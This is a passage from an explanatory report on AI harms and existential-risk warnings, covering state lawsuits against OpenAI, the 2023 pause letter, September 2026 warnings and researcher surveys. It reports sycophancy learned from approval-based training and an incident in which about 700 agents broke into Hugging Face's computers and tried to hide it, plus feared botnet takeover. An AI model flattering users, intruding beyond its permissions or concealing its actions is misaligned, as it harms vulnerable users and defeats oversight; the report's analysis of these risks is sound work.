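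OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted rules for the whole industry, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or other productive purposes, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). The suits are about the few teenagers who talk to ChatGPT for hours, and we can learn little about them from averages.

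A stronger point for OpenAI is that all the incidents may predate August, when it introduced a teen version with more protections. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) raises this possibility, but adds that the watchdog Common Sense Media found some of the new protections did not work as intended.

Causation will be difficult to prove, because among so many users, some would have harmed themselves whatever the chatbot wrote. Plaintiffs in seven private suits from November 2025 try to answer this objection by claiming that ChatGPT drove people to suicide or delusion even when they had no earlier mental health problems, according to Fortune (2025). Chat records can show what the chatbot wrote, but not whether the person would have come to harm without it.

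### Why both communities study the same chatbot

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments. Raters compare answers, a second program learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the developers then adjust the chatbot to score well with that program. People often prefer to hear that they are right, so the chatbot can learn to agree with them, which researchers call sycophancy. Most users find this merely irritating, but if someone believes that strangers are following him, the chatbot may sympathetically confirm it.

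This fault is familiar to AI safety researchers. The developers wanted a helpful chatbot but trained it to win approval, the same kind of mistake as with the robot vacuum cleaner in the 2015 research priorities document. A clear example came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

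An AI ethics researcher would look first at the people and the business around the same chatbot. She might ask why a company released it to lonely teenagers, whether it profits when they keep talking, and who is accountable for the result. Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), which represents the plaintiffs, makes a version of this argument, alleging that OpenAI rushed to release GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, without proper testing.

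The two explanations are compatible, since commercial pressure can lead a company to choose the wrong training signal and then miss the consequences. But they suggest different remedies. An age check would protect some children without changing how the model learns. A better training signal might help every user, but it would not settle whether a company should sell artificial friendship to a 14-year-old.

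Sycophancy is also evidence for one step in the argument about loss of control, that a system can learn a goal different from the one its developers intended. It isn't evidence for the later step, that such a system will resist correction, and OpenAI had little trouble withdrawing its update.

The states' lawyers go much further and put both kinds of concern into the same complaints. They cite a July 2026 incident in which an experimental OpenAI model broke into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, had already led 15 states in demanding an explanation (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026), and her suit includes a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents. Idaho's complaint lists lost loved ones, cyberattacks and "a plausible threat of civilizational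 collapse" in one sentence. Texas's suit, filed on 23 October, opens with a 2015 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world (Bot Mutiny, *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access*, 2026).

Consumer protection law makes this combination possible because it applies when a company misleads the public about its product, whatever the size of the danger. But the evidence for the separate claims is very uneven. A court can read a teenager's conversations and compare them with what OpenAI told parents, and it can examine how the model got into Hugging Face's computers. It has no comparable way to test Idaho's claim about civilisation, and Altman's remark is evidence only of what he said he expected in 2015.

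## The public warnings of 2023 and September 2026, and whether they distract from everyday harms

In spring 2023, an open letter asked companies to stop training more powerful AI models for six months. Two months later, Sam Altman signed a public statement about the risk of human extinction from AI, eight years after the remark that Texas quotes in its lawsuit. Another round of warnings began in September 2026. Each time, critics replied that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Researchers have since tested parts of this distraction argument.

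### A letter in March 2023 and a sentence in May

The Future of Life Institute dated its open letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-governmental organisations, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that the letter had more than 1,100 signatories by 29 March, including Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies. The letter leaked early, and some people maliciously added the names of others who had not signed.

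The letter dealt with more than extinction. An extract in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) includes questions about whether to automate "all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones" and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". Both questions are about choices for the future, not harms already under way.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories besides Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had left Google that month to speak about the dangers. Bengio and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed. The centre kept the statement short because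 it thought experts found it hard to voice such fears, and it wanted them to see how many colleagues felt the same.

The statement called for no particular measure, so the heads of the companies that would have had to pause could sign it. Amodei has since written that the idea of a pause "made little sense" in 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* also lists misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks, but the sentence that newspapers quoted did not include them.

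### The reply from the authors of "Stochastic Parrots"

The pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" as support, and the paper's authors objected. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) accused the letter of "fearmongering and AI hype". They traced its priorities to longtermism, the view that people today should give great moral weight to the distant future, and called longtermism a dangerous ideology. They wrote that the letter ignored present harms: companies exploiting workers and taking data, fake media spreading, and power concentrating in a few hands.

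They complained that fantasies of utopia or apocalypse distract people. They also argued that describing AI as a powerful mind leads people to trust what a chatbot tells them, and to blame the machine for harm instead of the company that built it. If they are right about this second point, such warnings would do damage even if they drew no attention away from other problems.

Gebru and colleagues wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their products do. They also wanted to give a say to the people AI affects most, such as migrants under automated border surveillance and workers who filter disturbing content. They agreed with the letter that "unelected tech leaders" should not make the decisions, but they did not want academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money to make them either.

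The critics' claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms was too strong. They had just praised its proposal for watermarks to help people recognise fake media, one of the three harms they had listed. The institute answered that discrimination, misinformation and lost work were "deeply concerning" and "not mutually exclusive" with its other worries, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for limits on autonomous weapons. This is good evidence of what the institute cared about, but the critics were objecting to the letter's effect.

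Margaret Mitchell, another author of "Stochastic Parrots", put the objection more personally. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The article also reported that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

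Coxon thought the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Researchers saw the danger but carried on because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped. Coxon also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

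Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him in public. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The figure is his personal judgement, but he had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, since he still worked for Anthropic.

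Four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down and gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was that a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's computers, the incident that several states later cited in their lawsuits. About 700 agents took part and tried to hide what they had done, according to ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026).

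The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared what more capable agents might do if they were just as misaligned. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months they might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of computers that an attacker secretly controls. That could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which would be a catastrophe but not an existential one.

He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Unlike the 2023 letter, his proposal did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought the models of 2023 had been too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, and compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He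 considered an extra year or two valuable now because researchers could learn from models that actually deceive and cheat.

| Warning | Who gave it | Main danger | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Researchers and business leaders, many outside the leading companies | Lost work and loss of control | A pause of at least six months |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Researchers and the heads of leading AI companies | Extinction | Priority, but no particular measure |
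| Coxon, September 2026 | A researcher who was resigning | Superintelligence that companies build recklessly | That companies not decide alone |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | A senior researcher still at Anthropic | Extinction | None |
| Amodei, September 2026 | The head of Anthropic | Loss of control, misuse and economic disruption | Slower progress under outside scrutiny |

Altman and Musk welcomed Amodei's proposal. Senator Bernie Sanders went further, promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In November, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but he outlined a law that would require audits, outside evaluators and speed limits on recursive self-improvement. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed some training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in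 new essay*).

### "AI is already killing people"

This time, one version of the distraction argument was about weapons. Nick French, an interviewer for the socialist magazine Jacobin, complained in *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026) that people were panicking about a future apocalypse while armed forces were already using AI to kill. He cited the drone that had killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July and Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza.

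His guest, Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, has long called for a ban on autonomous weapons, but he was not sure that the drone in Zaporizhzhia was fully autonomous. Someone had decided to attack gas tanks and had pointed the drone towards a particular petrol station. Weapons with similar abilities had existed for years, such as the Israeli Harpy, which circles until it detects an air defence radar and then crashes into it. Sparrow thought the July attack was new in that Russia had used such a drone, the drone contained a widely available chip, and civilians had reportedly died.

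French's point still holds after this correction, because people have died in attacks where software helped to find the target, even if a person chose what kind of target to hit. But the example doesn't fit the distraction argument well, because any attention the September warnings took from weapons came from a cause that both groups share. Some people who fear extinction have campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade, and the institute behind the pause letter paid for *Slaughterbots*.

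### The distraction argument in steps

By June 2023 the editors of the journal Nature had told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and called such stories "not constructive", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Most critics asserted that the warnings were a distraction without explaining how this would work. The fullest explanation came from Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay for Noema magazine. It has three premises:

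- The public, researchers, funders and governments have limited attention.
- Warnings about extinction draw attention away from everyday harms.
- Money, research and laws follow attention.

If all three are true, the warnings leave people who suffer everyday harms with less help. Richards and colleagues observe that a government passes only so many laws a year and an academic can't study every danger. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a frightening idea can come to dominate public debate.

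Häggström's point about resources also applies to attention. People's attention is limited, but the amount they give to AI can grow. Someone who reads about Coxon's resignation might otherwise have read about football, and might go on to read about biased hiring tools.

The distraction argument also assumes too close a link between attention and policy, since politicians who hear warnings of extinction can still focus on more immediate problems. After the pause letter, a group of members of the European Parliament wrote their own version, although they were sceptical about extinction. This may have helped to speed up the EU's AI Act, which covers many everyday harms. In Britain, the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural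 imposition*.

Richards and colleagues argue more convincingly that a law meant to address one danger can make another worse, even if legislators have enough time for both. Stopping companies from releasing their models openly might help to keep dangerous AI under control, but it would also make the models harder for outsiders to inspect and could protect monopolies.

They also claim that work on extinction can hinder work on known harms but not the reverse. This is hard to reconcile with their own premise. If a parliament has time for only one AI bill, a bill on discrimination also displaces one on loss of control. Their claim would hold if work on present harms also reduced the risk of extinction, which they believe it does. That may be true of research on deceptive chatbots, but it is hard to see how auditing a hiring tool would stop an AI system from escaping control.

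### Whether the companies gain from alarm

Many critics also ask why companies would warn the public about their own products. One suspicion is that companies do so because a product that might end the world sounds impressive to investors and customers. Another is that they want rules they can afford to comply with and smaller rivals can't. Companies might also prefer a debate about future machines to one about their liability today.

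In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues against Amodei but believes that his concern is genuine. Karpf notes, however, that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. In Karpf's view, every proposal in the September essay would benefit Anthropic, because the company wants the government to impose tests on its rivals that Anthropic already carries out. Karpf approvingly quotes a suggestion by Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could be much tougher in holding AI companies liable for harm.

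Karpf is most persuasive on the outside evaluators. Banks accept supervisors in their offices because the law requires it. An evaluator at Anthropic would work beside people who earn far more, might hope to join them, and could stay only as long as the company allowed. Karpf compares this arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose Enron's fraud. Amodei asked governments to require evaluators at other companies, and his November outline would make evaluators a legal requirement. That would answer part of the objection, provided the law also protected their pay and independence.

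Self-interest does not explain all the warnings. According to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026), Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt" and said he had left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested. Hinton gave up his job at Google. The warnings also encouraged Sanders to propose a ban on the technology that the companies are trying to build, which would hurt their business.

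The suspicion fits some warnings better than others, because a company loses nothing by signing a sentence that asks for no particular measure but does lose something by delaying a model. Critics have interests too. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a co-author of the Noema essay, is a vice-president at Google, which might welcome the conclusion that governments should not regulate AI like nuclear weapons. These interests don't determine whether the essay or the warnings are right.

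### The case that extinction is unlikely

Richards and colleagues accept that a superintelligent AI could in theory cause human extinction, but think it very unlikely. They say one species wipes out another by competing with it for resources, hunting it or changing its environment. They argue that AI does not compete with us, because people supply its electricity, chips and buildings, and that a superintelligent system would understand this and want to keep us alive. It could do without us only if machines ran everything from mining to power station repair, and robotics is advancing far more slowly than software.

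They call each step towards such an economy a checkpoint, where people could notice the danger and intervene. Arming AI would be another checkpoint. They wrote that if governments were building autonomous weapons capable of mass destruction, we should "be ringing alarm bells" whether or not the AI was superintelligent.

Checkpoints help only if people are willing to stop at them, and Coxon complained that researchers can see the danger and continue anyway because they expect their rivals to. An AI system might also do enormous damage before it could survive without people, either because it failed to plan that far ahead or because it did not care whether it survived. That damage could still fall short of extinction, so AI's dependence on people is a stronger reason to doubt extinction than to doubt catastrophe.

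The essay also compares the fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else. If we treat extinction as infinitely bad, any chance of it outweighs every other problem. This is a good objection to anyone who relies on tiny probabilities, but it doesn't apply to Hubinger, who thinks the chance is over 10%. A chance that high would justify making extinction a priority without treating it as infinitely bad.

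Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a different case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They called AI "normal" because they thought it resembled electricity or the internet, which took decades to change the world. Factory owners were slow to benefit from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories and retrain their workers. Similarly, a model can improve quickly in the laboratory while hospitals, courts and power companies take years to trust it with anything important, which gives people time to find faults and write rules.

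Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that a more intelligent system automatically gains more power, since people decide what it may do. They recommend making society more resilient, for example with better defences against cyberattacks. They oppose limiting advanced AI to a few approved companies because that would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies to prevent disaster. Like the point about open models in the Noema essay, this is an argument that some measures to prevent extinction would cause other harms.

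Slow adoption is reassuring only if the danger comes from adoption. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and one of the models involved was not yet on sale. Recursive self-improvement would also happen inside the companies, so the caution of customers such as hospitals would not slow it down. But the attack also partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the testers had deliberately removed safeguards. It is therefore better evidence of what the models can do than of how they behave under normal controls.

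Experts who spoke to ABC11 in September disagreed in much the same way. Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University thought extinction received far more publicity than its probability deserved, and that shortages of chips and good data would stop models from improving themselves beyond human control. He was more worried about a different catastrophe, in which a malicious person might use AI to make a biological weapon. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology thought a swarm with vague instructions might next attack hospitals.

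### What frightening headlines do to people's concerns

The best test of the distraction argument looked at individual people. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 different people. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

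They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

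If the distraction argument is right about individuals, the headlines about extinction should have lowered people's concern about immediate harms. The table gives the main changes, in points on the scale that participants used. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so some results would have looked significant by chance alone. The last column shows which results remained significant after they corrected for this.

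| What people judged after reading about extinction | Study | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
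| Impact of immediate harm if it happened | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Only one result supports the distraction argument. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. The drop was less than half a point out of ten and did not recur in the third study, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every kind of outcome. In the first study, concern about immediate harms rose.

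People in the experiments also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them, but thought that both would matter about equally if they happened. A much smaller survey, of 82 people, found that those who worried more about AI safety also tended to worry more about bias, though the link was weak. People who first answered questions about safety were no less concerned about bias afterwards, and were more in favour of policies against it. With so few participants, this is only a hint, but it agrees with the experiments.

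Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings draw attention away from everyday harms, but they measured concern, which is not quite the same as attention. Someone equally concerned about two dangers may have time to read about only one of them, or to write to a politician about only one. Participants also answered right after reading five headlines. Months of coverage might have a different effect, especially if stories about extinction replaced stories about discrimination on the front page.

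Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They find that concern grows more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, the warnings may distract from everyday harms less than critics fear. Coxon's posts reached a vast audience for a night after that paper appeared, but that does not mean they got people to act.

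### Attention, money and laws in 2023

We cannot learn from the experiments how funders and governments respond, but we can compare the months before the warnings of spring 2023 with the months after.

Google searches give a rough measure of public attention. Searches for "AI ethics" were about one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure normally varies) higher after the warnings than just before them. Searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by half as much, while those for "lethal autonomous weapons" fell by half a standard deviation. A simple statistical model that allowed for growing interest in AI as a whole found that interest in extinction had no clear effect on searches for algorithmic bias or autonomous weapons. Interest in extinction was associated with slightly fewer searches for "AI ethics" and clearly fewer for "copyright", but with more for the Algorithmic Justice League,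 which Joy Buolamwini founded. The model assumes that nothing else affected both interest in extinction and these other searches, which is unlikely, so the results are weak evidence in either direction.

Grants provide better evidence about funding. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million for three years, or about $443,000 a year. The foundation's support for the institute Timnit Gebru founded rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on the present effects of AI.

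Buolamwini had warned in October that talk of "hypothetical existential harms" shifts money and legislative attention. Her own organisation's grant does not disprove this, since foundations often take months to decide and may have settled these grants before the warnings. Funding for work on everyday harms could also have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. But funding for two of the best-known groups in AI ethics did not suddenly collapse.

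Governments' responses were more mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the end of October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of advanced models, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills that year on privacy, workers' rights and faked images. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four discussions about risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. That division of labour is reasonable unless those bodies neglect the work, in which case it distracts from everyday harms.

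These comparisons are relevant to the premise that money and laws follow attention, and they give little sign that everyday harms lost out on either in 2023. But nobody can observe what the same foundations and legislators would have done without the warnings. A count of bills also leaves out how many hours committees spent on each subject, which experts they invited, and which bills they dropped for lack of time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats Hoes and Gilardi's experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions.

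All this evidence predates September 2026, when the warnings reached more people and came with more detailed proposals for laws. The five principles in Amodei's November essay all concern advanced AI, and none deals with discrimination or surveillance. If Congress adopted them and then felt it had dealt with AI, the critics would have a strong example of the warnings distracting from everyday harms. But eight states sued OpenAI over harm to ordinary users barely a month after Coxon resigned, and some of them used the fear of catastrophe to strengthen their case.

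Better data on grants and hearings would not end the argument, because people also disagree about how likely extinction is. If the chance is negligible, any time legislators spend on it is wasted, even if it takes no time from other AI problems. If Hubinger is right that the chance of extinction within a decade exceeds 10%, taking some time from other problems would be justified, and few people would call that a distraction.

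## What researchers say when they are asked

People who argue about extinction often cite AI researchers' views, and two surveys seem to support opposite conclusions. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something about as bad. Half gave a chance of 5% or more. In summer 2024, a team at University College London asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, and only 3.4% named existential risk.

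Both figures can be right, because a person can take a danger seriously without it being their biggest worry. But each figure also depends on how the team chose participants, worded its question and sorted the answers. Two other surveys provide more information about autonomous weapons.

### Four surveys and their questions

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) asked the most direct question about weapons, in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In autumn 2019 they surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, asking whether they would support or oppose others in their country "working on the development of lethal autonomous weapons" for its military. The survey used a fairly standard definition of such weapons.

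AI Impacts contacted authors from six leading conferences and journals for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) and paid those who took part. It randomly gave each participant one of three versions of its main question on extinction. In the simplest version, it asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A second version added a limit of 100 years, and a third was about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI.

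For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, the London team (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) sent survey invitations to authors who had posted AI papers on a public website since 2020. Most of the questions were multiple choice, but one was open: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read 3,718 replies and sorted them into 51 categories, putting some in two or three.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 participants rated 24 risks over three rounds, and also picked the three they were "most concerned about causing harm over the next 5 years". Participants needed experience or publications in AI risk and governance, so their answers reflect the views of risk specialists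 more than those of AI researchers in general.

| Survey | When people answered | Number of participants | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 16 September to 13 October 2019 | 524 | 17% of 3,030 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% of about 20,000 |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 20 June to 22 July 2024 | 4,260 | 4% to 8% of 99,516 |
| Saeri and colleagues | September to November 2025 | 272 | 20% of the 826 invitations the team could track |

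The London survey's response rate is given as a range because the two teams count it differently. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, the share of invited people who started the survey. Only 5.3% finished it, and the team analysed answers from 4.3%. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the group's methods, puts the London rate at 4% and the group's own at 15%, but that 15% includes anyone who answered at least one question. About 14% of the people AI Impacts invited reached the end of its survey, compared with about 5% for London.

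### How 5% and 3.4% fit together

AI Impacts let researchers report concern of any strength, while the London question recorded only the strongest concern. The example below uses invented numbers for 100 researchers who answer both questions. The numbers resemble the real answers to the simplest version of AI Impacts' question, which had a median (the middle answer) of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

| Researchers | Probability each one gives | Name existential risk as greatest worry | Name alignment or control | Name something else |
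|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 25 | 1% | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 15 | 5% | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 20 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 10 | 80% | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **100** | **Median 5%, mean 16%** | **3** | **4** | **93** |

The median probability the researchers give for extinction is 5%, yet only three of the 100 name existential risk as their greatest worry. Someone can consistently give extinction a 5% chance and worry most about fake news, because fake news is already here.

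In the example, the two results are harder to reconcile for the 20 researchers who think disaster at least as likely as not, because 13 of them name some other worry. They might think the disaster is far off, distrust their own number, or have been thinking of people permanently losing influence rather than everyone dying. Still, if many researchers firmly believed in probabilities this high, we would expect more of them to mention the danger unprompted, so the London result is a reason to be careful with the highest answers to AI Impacts. Neither team asked the same people both questions, so we can't check whether the researchers who give high probabilities also name other worries.

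The Delphi study suggests that the type of question affects how experts rank risks. Overreliance on AI came eighth among the experts' top concerns but only twentieth when they rated how severe each risk would be. Experts rated severity only in areas they knew but chose their top concerns from the whole list, which may explain part of the difference.

The 3.4% also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. It had separate categories for "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%), which many people in AI safety would count as part of the same fear. Together, the three categories cover between 4.0% of researchers, if the replies overlapped as much as possible, and 8.4%, if no reply fell into more than one category. The paper does not report the overlap. The "existential risk" category was itself fairly broad, since it included fear of "catastrophic or irreversible harm".

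Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling future AI. She also says that the categories involved subjective judgement. The team discussed and refined them, but the paper does not report how often two people would put the same reply in the same category.

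Only 10.6% of researchers were in the largest category, malicious use. Bias had 4.5% and privacy 4.0%, hardly more than the 3.4% for existential risk. If 3.4% meant that researchers did not take extinction seriously, 4.5% would mean nearly the same about discrimination. O'Donovan and colleagues write that only 3% of researchers "prioritise" existential risks, but their question can't show this, because people can have several priorities.

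### Researchers who hold both concerns

AI Impacts also asked how much concern other scenarios deserved. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the results, more than half of the researchers thought misinformation, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern. DailyAI reports that 86% were concerned about deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) and over 70% about manipulation of public opinion.

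Some of the researchers who worry about deepfakes must also fear a catastrophe. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction. The lowest figure is about 38 of every 100 researchers. If 86 of every 100 worry about deepfakes, at most 14 of those 38 do not, which leaves at least 24 with both concerns. The real number is probably higher, since there is no obvious reason why people who fear extinction would be less worried about deepfakes than other researchers.

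Zhang and colleagues found a similar mixture four years earlier. They showed each researcher five issues from a list of 13 and asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage them carefully over the next ten years. The scale ran from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important).

| Issue | Average importance |
|---|---|
| Fairness and transparency in criminal justice | 2.59 |
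| Failures of critical systems, such as a power outage lasting several days | 2.57 |
| Surveillance | 2.53 |
| Treaties against misuse of lethal autonomous weapons | 2.47 |
| Making AI safe and aligned with human values | 2.35 |
| Support for people who lose their jobs to automation | 2.27 |
| Fairness and transparency in hiring | 2.18 |
| Competition between the United States and China | 1.77 |

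Neither everyday harms nor larger disasters ranked higher as a group. Researchers rated unfair software in courts as the most important issue but unfair hiring software as the second least important, perhaps because they thought losing one's freedom was worse than losing a job offer.

The London survey also gives some evidence against a simple trade-off between concern about catastrophe and concern about everyday harm. In the survey, 51% of researchers thought AGI was inevitable. About 5% of this group named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of the other researchers. They were also more likely to name privacy (5% compared with 2%). Hype was the worry they named less often (2% compared with 10%). The two groups may therefore disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about whether everyday harms matter.

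Researchers' concerns also differ by gender. In the London survey, 8% of women named bias as their main worry, compared with 4% of men. Women made up 18% of that sample, and 91% of respondents to Zhang and colleagues' survey were men. A field with more women might well rank its concerns differently.

### Looking for weapons in the answers

Researchers' opposition to work on lethal autonomous weapons is among the clearest results in these surveys. In a 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that 58% of researchers strongly opposed others in their country working on such weapons, and nearly three-quarters opposed it at least somewhat. Far fewer strongly opposed other military and intelligence work, with 20% against work on surveillance for intelligence agencies and 6% against work on military transport and supplies.

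The team then asked opponents what they would do if their own organisation decided to develop such weapons. Three-quarters said they would avoid the project, and 42% said they would resign or threaten to, which was 31% of all the researchers who had answered the weapons question. A quarter of all who had answered that question said they would speak out publicly. These answers are hypothetical, and it is much easier to threaten resignation in an anonymous survey than to a manager. Still, the survey took place little more than a year after the protests at Google, and 59% of researchers supported the company's decision not to renew its Project Maven contract, while only 9% opposed it.

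Weapons barely appear in the London results, and none of the 51 categories is about them. The team's example of "malicious use" comes from a researcher who worried about how "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations" would use AI, and who added that rogue superintelligence was not the concern. Karanam notes that few people who mentioned misuse described a particular case, so we can't tell how many others in that category were thinking of weapons. In answer to a separate question, researchers were much less keen on government funding for military AI than for health care and education.

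These results are compatible because the 2019 question measured a moral objection, while the London question measured which danger came to mind first. A researcher may think it wrong for colleagues to build a weapon and still worry more about misinformation.

AI Impacts asked researchers about dangerous groups using AI to make something powerful, rather than about autonomous weapons. DailyAI lists this scenario, which it describes as engineered weapons, among those that concerned over 70% of researchers. A virus designed with AI's help would fit, but it doesn't select targets the way an autonomous drone does.

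In the Delphi study, by contrast, weapons seem to come first. "Weapons & cyberattacks" was the most common top concern, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by concentration of power at 23.5%. If experts had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%.

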